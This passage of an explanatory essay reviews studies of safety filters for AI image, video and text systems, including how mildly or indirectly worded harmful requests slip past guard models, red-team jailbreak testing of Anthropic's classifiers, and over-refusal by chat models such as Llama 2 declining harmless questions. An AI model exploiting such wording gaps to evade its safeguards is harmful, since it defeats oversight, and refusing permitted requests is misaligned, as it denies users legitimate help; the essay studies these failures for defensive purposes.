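| Political persuasion | 95.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 0.9% |

The filters were strictest on self-harm, where they missed almost nothing but raised the most false alarms. They raised fewer false alarms on violence, but if only one video in 100 were violent, only about a quarter of the videos they blocked for violence would actually be violent. The true share could be higher, because ordinary requests are probably easier to recognise as harmless than the ones in this test.

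OpenAI's newest figures for images, from September 2026, measure something different. They show what happened to each prompt designed to produce a forbidden picture. These are the results for Sunburst, one of the two models in ChatGPT Images 2.5:

| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Harmful picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.5% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.4% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.6% |
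| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.1% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.7% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.9% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.6% |
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.1% |

In every category except sexual content, the generator usually produced a safe picture. This protects against disguised requests in a way that a filter can't, because there is no harmful content to detect.

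The filters did worst on wrongdoing. The percentages imply that seven harmful pictures out of 245 prompts got through, while the filters blocked 25. For violence, three got through and the filters blocked about 76. A picture that helps someone commit a crime, such as a forged document, may look ordinary, whereas gore is easy to recognize. That would fit the mimicry pattern, but OpenAI published no examples, and seven pictures are too few to show much.

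OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate for this version. The "blocked" column may include false alarms, since a request blocked at the start might have produced a harmless picture.

The previous version is a better test of disguise because OpenAI measured the prompt and image checks separately. In its standard mode, slightly more harmful pictures got past both checks than expected by chance, which could indicate disguise. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 also covers a "thinking" mode, which reasons about the request before drawing. The image check caught 76.9% of the 464 harmful pictures this mode produced, while the prompt check caught only 47.8%.

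The prompt check caught 49 of the 107 pictures that the image check missed (46%), almost the same as its rate on all 464. The pictures that the image check missed were therefore hardly any harder for the prompt check, which is evidence against a single disguise that fools both. Innocent wording could still fool the prompt check alone. The thinking mode had already turned most of the forbidden requests into safe pictures, and the requests that remained may have been the less obvious ones.

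Google has published less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card for a video model released in May, describes safety testing and filters but gives no blocking rates. It distinguishes deliberate misuse from failures during "benign use". Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* gives an example of the second kind, in which a user asks for a video of a civil conflict and gets extreme gore. The prompt's wording is harmless, so there is little reason for a prompt filter to block it, but an output filter should catch the gore because it is undisguised.

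### Ten image tools and public health

Outside researchers got much worse results with other kinds of harm. Chu, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Safeguards Against the Creation of Images*, tested ten image tools in May 2025. They asked for pictures that promoted tanning beds, vaping or drinking during pregnancy as safe or healthy, made teenage smokers look cool, or stigmatised overweight people. Each tool received 100 such requests and 100 control requests with the harmful element removed:

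| Tool | Harmful pictures made | Control requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Reve | 98 | 0 |
| Stability AI Dream Studio | 89 | 0 |
| Ideogram | 70 | 0 |
| Midjourney | 65 | 0 |
| Gemini | 64 | 0 |
| Recraft | 53 | 16 |
| Flux AI Image Generator | 52 | 3 |
| Meta AI | 21 | 0 |
| Adobe Firefly | 9 | 0 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0 | 0 |

Requests about vaping produced harmful pictures most often, 64% of the time, and requests about alcohol in pregnancy did so least often, 43% of the time. Two reviewers judged the pictures separately and agreed 97% of the time, so people could see the harm.

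Many of these pictures would look like ordinary advertising. A picture of a healthy young person with a vape contains no blood or nudity for a classifier to detect. But the requests stated the harmful message openly, so the text was enough for prompt filters to identify it, and ChatGPT's perfect score shows that a system could act on it.

The most likely explanation for most of the failures is that the companies had no rule against such pictures or didn't enforce it. The results for individual tools support this. Recraft made harmful pictures for 19 of 20 requests about tanning beds but for none about teenage smokers. Ideogram made them for all 20 requests about teenage smokers but for only one of 20 requests for pictures stigmatising overweight people. A general failure to catch harmful pictures that look pleasant wouldn't produce such sharp differences between topics.

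The control requests were also very easy, and one asked only for a picture of a person. A tool could accept all 100 and still refuse to make an anti-smoking poster, which looks much more like the harmful pictures.

Chu and colleagues also sent 50 requests to each of two video tools in June 2025. OpenAI's original Sora made harmful videos for 26 of the requests and Google's Flow for 15. Sora complied with all ten requests about teenage smoking, although a month earlier ChatGPT, from the same company, had either refused each request on that subject or made it harmless. Sora 2's high scores came later and covered other kinds of harm, so they don't contradict these results.

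Fake news photographs raise a similar problem because they look like real ones, and a filter can't detect the harm without information that the claim they support is false. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, found that Google's Nano Banana Pro made pictures to support all 30 false claims they tried.

Hateful requests could test disguised wording more directly. ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, tested 50 requests on video tools including Sora 2 and Veo 3 for *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. Some requests were openly hateful and others used coded language. If both groups asked for equally harmful videos, the difference in how often they were blocked would show how much the coded wording helped requests get past the filters.

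### Moderation tools on openly harmful pictures

People who run an open generator on their own computers can leave out the filters, which leaves any screening to the platform where they post the pictures. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three moderation tools that such a platform might use. The researchers made pictures with five open models, with the models' external filters switched off, and had 1,500 of the results labelled by at least four people each.

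The requests asked openly for harmful content. Of the pictures meant to be gory, 89% contained violence. The rates were lower for requests for sexual content (48%), hate (46%), harmful stereotypes (44%) and self-harm (35%). The table shows how well each tool recognised the harmful pictures, in percent:

| Category | Recall: ShieldGemma | Recall: OpenAI | Recall: Amazon Rekognition | Precision: ShieldGemma | Precision: OpenAI | Precision: Amazon Rekognition |
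|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 20 | 30 | 71 | 10 | 98 | 65 |
| Violence | 37 | 69 | 63 | 59 | 93 | 94 |
| Self-harm | 59 | 15 | 65 | 9 | 93 | 18 |
| Hate | 56 | 4 | 7 | 22 | 4 | 100 |
| Stereotypes | 32 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Recall was poor even though the pictures were not deliberately disguised. Some of the missed pictures were only mildly harmful, but Giakoumoglou and colleagues still counted them as harmful.

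OpenAI's tool missed 85% of the self-harm pictures, mainly because its scores often stayed below the 0.5 threshold that the researchers used. Yet given one self-harm picture and one without self-harm, it would score the first higher about 95% of the time. The same figure for sexual pictures was 92%. A platform could therefore catch more of these pictures by lowering the threshold.

That wouldn't work for stereotypes, where all three tools did no better than guessing. OpenAI's tool also ranked hateful pictures no better than chance, and it has no category for hate in images. People also agreed less about these two categories, with an agreement score of about 0.6, compared with above 0.8 for sexual content, violence and self-harm. One picture that divided them showed a rally with British flags, which might or might not suggest hostility to foreigners, so part of the problem in such cases is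 how the category is defined.

Giakoumoglou and colleagues suggest that the tools did badly partly because they had learned mostly from real photographs. That is plausible, but they didn't test the tools on comparable photographs.

### Photographs and paintings

An older study did make that comparison. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, collected about 10,000 pictures, roughly half from the web and half from a gallery of AI-made images, and labelled them as safe or unsafe. They then tested eight classifiers, all of them old by now. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall. A dash means that the classifier doesn't cover the category:

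| Classifier | Trained on | Sexual: web | Sexual: AI-made | Violence: web | Violence: AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | Real-world images | 0.65 | 0.60 | – | – |
| NSFW Detector | Real-world images | 0.78 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real-world images | – | – | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| MultiHeaded | AI-made images | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4V | General use | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

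The classifiers trained on real-world images did worse on AI-made ones in these categories, and the one trained on AI-made images did better. This suggests that classifiers work better on the kind of images they were trained on. But Q16 scored 0.84 on "shocking" AI-made pictures, up from 0.63 on real-world ones, so AI-made images don't always lower scores. The real-world and AI-made sets also contained different pictures, and a larger share of the AI-made ones were unsafe, which affects F1.

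Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often missed nudity and violence in pictures with an artistic style or laid out as a grid of smaller pictures. To check this, they took photographs that the classifiers had correctly flagged and made some versions that looked like oil paintings and others that arranged the picture in a grid. After they removed any whose content had changed, they had 17 photographs and 153 altered versions. The classifiers generally got fewer right as the painted effect became stronger or the grid finer.

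This is close to the like-for-like test that the Elsagate comparison needs, but it is very small. The team also started with photographs that the classifiers had labelled correctly, so the classifiers' scores could only stay the same or fall.

The grids help to separate disguise from unfamiliarity. Repeating a violent photograph four times doesn't make it look friendlier, but the classifiers did worse, so the layout or the smaller pictures must have been the cause. The painted style, like the redrawing of the Minion videos, could have disguised the violence or just been unfamiliar to the classifiers. The team didn't test a grimmer style, which might have shown which it was.

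If unfamiliarity is the main problem, training on AI-made pictures should help. Qu and colleagues trained a vision-language model on most of their collection and tested it on 800 AI-made pictures from another source. It scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for GPT-4V. Two simpler classifiers trained on the same collection scored 0.65 and 0.50, so the new examples alone didn't guarantee a better result. The team didn't train a version without the AI-made pictures, so it is unclear how much those pictures helped.

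People also disagree about whether a painted nude is harmful. Qu and colleagues counted nudity as unsafe in any style, but acknowledged that the question is open. A platform that allows nude paintings would consider some of the classifiers' supposed mistakes correct.

### A classifier that reads the rules

A classifier could avoid that problem by reading the platform's policy along with the picture. *SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes one built from a small vision-language model. An operator can change the written rules without retraining the model, which can give either a category alone or a category with a short explanation.

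The team trained the model on more than 500,000 images from a large web collection, using several kinds of question about each image. For some questions, the team left the correct category out of the policy, and the model had to avoid choosing that category. This taught the model to apply the policy it was given instead of relying on labels it had learned earlier.

SafeVision's results depend heavily on the test. It chose the right category for 92% of pictures in one of the team's own collections and 91% in another, while GPT-4o scored 83% and 76%. Most pictures in the second collection were AI-made, so SafeVision can classify at least some AI-made pictures correctly. That collection's rules classify paintings and sculptures of naked people as normal, which is the opposite of the approach in *UnsafeBench*.

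On *UnsafeBench*, SafeVision scored 71%, about the same as GPT-4o's 70%. It wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless pictures, compared with 2% to 3% on Xu and colleagues' own collections. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 7%, but the other published figures imply that it caught only about half of the harmful pictures, while SafeVision caught roughly 70%. Xu and colleagues had adapted the written policy to each collection's categories, but this didn't close the gap between SafeVision's results on *UnsafeBench* and on their own collections.

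They also tested SafeVision on eight categories they described as new to it, giving it a written definition and four text examples. It did about as well as general vision-language models and much better than other specialised ones. But several of the categories weren't very new, because SafeVision's training rules already covered guns, alcohol, drugs, fires and bullying. Gambling and cults were a better test of whether it could follow an unfamiliar rule. A smaller version tended to fall back on its old categories even when given new definitions.

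SafeVision is fast enough to check pictures before a user sees them. It took about 0.3 seconds per picture when it also gave an explanation, compared with five seconds for GPT-4o. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs testing on real websites.

A company could give such a classifier one policy for adults and another for small children. The children's policy might forbid characters who scream in pain, which would block the frightening rabbit but allow the calm one. The company would still have to know which policy to apply when a parent asks for the picture.

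## Harmful text in harmless wording

Image filters often fail because they can't recognise something in a picture. Text filters have an initial advantage because, unlike the metadata classifiers trained on Elsagate videos, they receive the whole message, including the harmful part.

A text's surface is its vocabulary, tone and genre, such as a joke, a headline or a polite question. Its payload is what it asserts or what it enables someone to do. For example, the sentence "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white" contains no word that a filter would normally block, but it implies that other races make places worse. A chatbot's answer can sound as calm as a textbook and still help someone make a weapon.

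### Hateful posts without slurs

The sentence about the best places to live comes from *Latent Hatred* (ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues, 2021), a study of implicit hate speech, defined as coded or indirect language that disparages people for characteristics such as race or gender. The researchers collected 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups and picked out those with each movement's typical vocabulary. They removed any that an existing classifier rated offensive or that contained a word from either of two lists of slurs and swear words. In a sample of the rest, crowd workers labelled 4,909 tweets implicitly hateful, 933 explicitly hateful and 13,291 not hateful.

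Perspective, a free moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 61% of the implicitly hateful tweets (recall), and 50% of the tweets it flagged were hateful (precision), for an F1 score of 0.55. Judging from those figures, about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so flagging every tweet would have given an F1 of about 0.53. The best model the team trained on its own examples had an F1 of 0.70 but missed 27% of the hateful tweets.

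The team examined 100 of that model's misses. About 15 involved coded symbols or hashtags, which a platform could add to a list. Detecting most of the others would have required more understanding. A quarter depended on how a tweet framed a person or group, such as a headline that mentions the religion of three convicted men. Others relied on irony, metaphor or common knowledge.

The model seemed to detect some kinds of hate better than others. It let through 36% of tweets that glorified hateful movements but under 6% of threats. However, the team had found only 57 threats at first and raised the number to 666 by adding tweets that another model had picked out and examples from other collections. Both additions may have been easier to classify.

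People also found these tweets hard to label. All three crowd workers agreed on only 45.6% of the sample, although at least two agreed on 95.3%. If the Elsagate comparison holds, a careful viewer should still see the harm, but these results support that only moderately well.

Hateful posts often name a minority, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. In one earlier collection, over 93% of the posts that mentioned Jewish people were labelled toxic. To address this, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, with about as many harmless statements as hateful ones for each group. The name of a group therefore doesn't help a classifier identify the hateful statements. Slurs and swear words are little help either, because 98.2% of the statements contain none.

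Training on these statements improved an older classifier, HateBERT. Given one hateful and one harmless statement from ToxiGen, its chance of scoring the hateful one higher rose from 57% to 96%. On three collections of human-written text, that chance rose less, from 47–60% to 66–71%, so some of the improvement may have come from learning GPT-3's style. The labels were also noisy, because they recorded what GPT-3 was supposed to write. In one check of 62 statements meant to be hateful, people agreed with the label on only about two-thirds.

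### Implicit and explicit hate side by side

In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services on two collections of implicit hate and two of explicit hate. One of the implicit collections was ToxiGen. The other, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, consists of social media posts that imply stereotypes. The table shows the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed:

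| Service | ToxiGen (implicit) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit) | Civil Comments (explicit) | HateXplain (explicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52 | 25 | 8 | 20 |
| Google | 36 | 22 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 54 | 53 | 26 | 9 |
| Microsoft | 64 | 42 | 28 | 10 |
| Perspective | 75 | 55 | 21 | 21 |

(The published figure for OpenAI on ToxiGen is 33%, but that doesn't fit its published accuracy, which implies about 54%.)

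Every service missed more harmful texts on both implicit collections than on either explicit one. Google's missed the fewest, but only because it flagged so much. It wrongly flagged between 39% and 77% of the harmless texts, depending on the collection. The service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

Results for small guard models are less consistent. Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025), in *HatePrototypes*, tested two of them. The scores below are F1, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

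| Guard model | HateXplain (explicit) | OLID (explicit) | Tweets from *Latent Hatred* (implicit) | Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ-Guard 3B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

BLOOMZ-Guard did clearly worse on implicit hate. Llama Guard got its lowest score on OLID, a collection of openly offensive tweets, so mild wording can't be the main reason for that score.

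Proskurina and colleagues also classified texts without using the guards' own verdicts. They averaged a guard's internal representations of known hateful texts, did the same for harmless ones, and assigned each new text to the closer average. This raised Llama Guard's score on the Social Bias Inference Corpus from 0.52 to 0.70. Like the image models that couldn't read hidden words, this guard had more information about the harm than its verdicts reflected.

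None of these comparisons is like for like, because the implicit and explicit collections differ in their messages, their sources and the people who labeled them. Implicit posts may express milder opinions as well as use milder words.

### The same request in three wordings

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, removed most of these differences. The study took 647 harmful requests to chatbots and compared three versions of each, which made the same request in indirect, direct or blunt wording. Two language models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. Each guard's threshold was the one at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary, harmless prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each guard flagged:

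| Guard model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 77 | 94 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 89 | 99 |
| WildGuard | 54 | 88 | 99 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 59 | 74 | 76 |

This tests the first Elsagate prediction, and all four guards behaved as predicted. The guard that reasons from a written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard, depended least on wording. But it also caught the fewest blunt requests, so its consistency comes partly from missing requests that the others caught.

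A lower threshold would help some guards more than others. Given one indirectly worded harmful request and one ordinary prompt, WildGuard scores the harmful one higher 96% of the time, so its scores still mostly separate the two. For Llama Guard 3, the figure drops from 99% with blunt wording to 70% with indirect wording. Adding a second guard barely helps, because the guards tend to miss the same requests.

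A guard could reasonably treat mild wording as a sign of safety. Suppose that 60% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones are blunt. If 1% of all requests are harmful, a blunt request has a 17% chance of being harmful and a mild one has a 0.4% chance. Mild wording would therefore lower the score, as a nursery-rhyme title would for a violent cartoon. In real traffic, vague questions about dangerous subjects often do come from harmless people, and a guard can't check intent as Karne's judges could.

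But the guards seem to go further than this would justify. Karne measured how Qwen3Guard's internal activity changed, on average, between indirect and blunt versions of the same request. Without changing the text, Karne then added that change to the guard's activity as it processed indirect requests that the chatbot behind it would have answered. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. The change had nearly as strong an effect when it was measured on harmless requests. Qwen3Guard was therefore treating bluntness as harmful even when the bluntness added no information about what the person wanted.

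### Harmless questions with alarming words

If a filter relies on alarming words, it should also flag harmless text that contains them. In 2023, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe questions to test this, such as where to buy a can of coke or how to kill weeds in a garden. They also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The table shows how often the chat models of the time refused outright:

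| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original safety instructions | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 partly refused another 21.6% of the safe questions. For example, it declined to suggest ways to kill time at an airport, then suggested ways to pass the time there.

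Röttger and colleagues blamed the refusals on excessive sensitivity to certain words. That explains the airport answer well, but other refusals look more like the result of a strict rule. When someone asked how to kill a player in the game Call of Duty, Llama 2 refused to help anyone kill, "whether in a video game or in real life". Its answer evidently took the game into account. Of GPT-4's 16 refusals, 13 concerned the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. OpenAI may have preferred a few unnecessary refusals about fictional characters to the risk of leaking a real person's data.

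The newest figures on these questions are much lower than Llama 2's, but they are for guard models rather than chat models. In July 2026, *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reported that its guard, Arbiter, wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe questions. A newer guard, in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), wrongly flagged 4.0%. The other published scores imply that the newer guard made only two fewer false alarms than Arbiter (10 versus 12) and missed three more unsafe questions (nine versus six).

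XSTest has been public for three years, so developers have had time to train on similar questions. On the newer and harder test in *TRACE* (2026), PolyGuard-8B, one of the better-balanced of 18 guard models, wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe prompts and missed 9.6% of unsafe ones. At those rates, if one prompt in 100 were unsafe, only about 9% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe.

### Why both errors matter

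A guard that misses mildly worded threats may just have too high a threshold, and one that flags questions about killing weeds may just have too low a threshold. But a badly set threshold can't explain both errors in the same guard.

A guard that is simply inaccurate would also make both errors, but it should make them on all kinds of text. A guard that relies on vocabulary should miss harmful texts mainly when the wording is mild and raise false alarms mainly when the wording is alarming. OpenAI's service showed this pattern in the tests by Hartmann and colleagues. It missed about 54% of the hateful statements in ToxiGen and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless ones. On HateXplain, where the hate is explicit, it missed 9% and wrongly flagged 41%. Yet it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones equally well in both collections, about 87% of the time. The scores for HateXplain were apparently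 higher across the board, for hateful and harmless texts alike. (OpenAI released a new moderation model in September 2024, after these tests.)

Other evidence that guard models rely on vocabulary is mixed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with a plain list of blocked words. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, two guards scored about 0.5 against the list and the third scored 0.25. The guards agreed only weakly with three other filters. Hateful text contains more slurs than other text, so some agreement with the list is inevitable, and a score of 0.5 doesn't show that the guards were reacting to the words.

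The text around a request can also affect a guard's verdict. Some chatbots look up documents before they answer, and the guard then receives those documents along with the question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that harmless Wikipedia articles made guards more likely to judge a question safe. This reduced false alarms on safe questions but also made the guards miss some unsafe ones. The guards may have learned to associate an encyclopedia's style with safety, in which case the genre would act as a disguise. The study also suggests that a guard may default to "safe" when the extra text makes it uncertain.

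Some apparent misses come from missing context rather than wording. The error analysis in *GLiGuard* (2026) includes indirect requests without any alarming words, but also phrases like "Are you doing well today?" that annotators had labelled unsafe for a benchmark after seeing the whole conversation. The guard received only the one line, so its safe verdict was reasonable.

Karne found that training Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings raised its recall from 24% to 98% on the requests that the chatbot would have answered, but also made it flag more harmless text. To reduce these false alarms, Karne added harmless questions that contain alarming words, taken from a test of excessive refusals. This erased the guard's gains on other benchmarks, because it learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of safety. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings worked better,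 because wording then no longer predicted the label. Recall was 89%, with fewer false alarms than before.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, trains its classifiers on a wide range of wordings from the start. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted subjects. For chemical weapons, the permitted subjects include high-school chemistry and common medications, and the restricted ones include how to acquire or purify certain chemicals. The training then works as follows:

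1. A language model writes requests and answers that cover both lists.
2. Software translates and paraphrases them, which changes the wording but not the label.
3. One classifier learns to judge requests and another learns to judge answers. The second updates its score as the chatbot writes and can stop an answer halfway.

The permitted list matters as much as the restricted one because, without it, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of chemicals as suspicious and start refusing chemistry homework questions. If the rules change, Anthropic can edit the lists and generate new examples.

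In an automated test, a version of Claude with these classifiers refused over 95% of deliberate attempts to get forbidden chemical-weapons information, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the share of real conversations that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about one in 260 conversations, and increased the computation needed by 23.7%. People spent over 3,000 hours trying to defeat an earlier version of the system, and none of them got full answers to all ten test questions, but that version refused far more harmless requests.

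Testers later found ways to make a request or an answer look harmless when a classifier judged it alone. Anthropic therefore replaced the separate checks with a classifier that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this change and a second one that reduces computation. A very lightweight check, which uses the chatbot's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a full-sized classifier. The system then combines the two scores.

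| System | Computing cost, relative to separate checks | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Answer judged with its conversation | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| The same, in two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the chatbot's internal activity | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. The separate checks added roughly 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot, while the final system adds less than 1%.

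The security figures come from very few cases. Testers found one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts, when the original rate would have produced about four. That could easily be luck. But the three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, compared with an expected 18 or 19, so judging answers in context probably does help. (The test questions and rewards also changed along the way.)

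The new design explains only part of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05%, since Anthropic's later version of the separate checks already refused only 0.073%. The rate is also an average over all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. If 1% of conversations concerned related science and all the refusals were among them, one in 20 of those would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the check that needs little compute flagged more harmless scientific requests than the full-sized classifier did. Chemistry students may therefore be wrongly refused, much as YouTube mistook some human video creators for makers of AI slop.

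These results seem to conflict with Karne's findings that checks on a chatbot's internal activity were mostly even more sensitive to wording than the text guards, and that combining monitors hardly helped. Anthropic's combination worked much better than either part alone. One likely reason for the difference is that Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow subject and were trained on many paraphrases. They also check the answer, which may spell out what an indirect request left unsaid, while Karne's monitors checked only the request. Checking the finished picture as well as the prompt gives an image generator a similar advantage.

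A written constitution would be harder to apply to implicit hate. It is fairly easy to list chemicals that are too dangerous to help a stranger purify, but people often disagree about whether a sarcastic remark on immigration is hateful. Training a classifier on more paraphrases of the remark doesn't settle how it should be labelled.

### Readers who want the harmful text

A small child who watches a fake Peppa Pig episode expects a real one, and the parent who allowed it may too. By contrast, a person who uses mild wording to ask a chatbot how to make a poison knows what they are asking for. The wording may get the request past the filter, but it doesn't mislead the person asking, who is the only one to receive the answer.

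Hateful posts fall somewhere in between. They circulate in public, and some readers may absorb a stereotype without noticing, but sympathisers usually understand a coded post. ElSherief and colleagues point out that coded language also lets extremist groups deny what they meant, which is useful to them even where there is no filter.

Private requests also don't need a recommendation system, so private chats have no equivalent of YouTube's measures against makers who wanted views, such as cutting their advertising income. User reports don't help much either, because someone who gets the dangerous instructions they wanted has no reason to report them.
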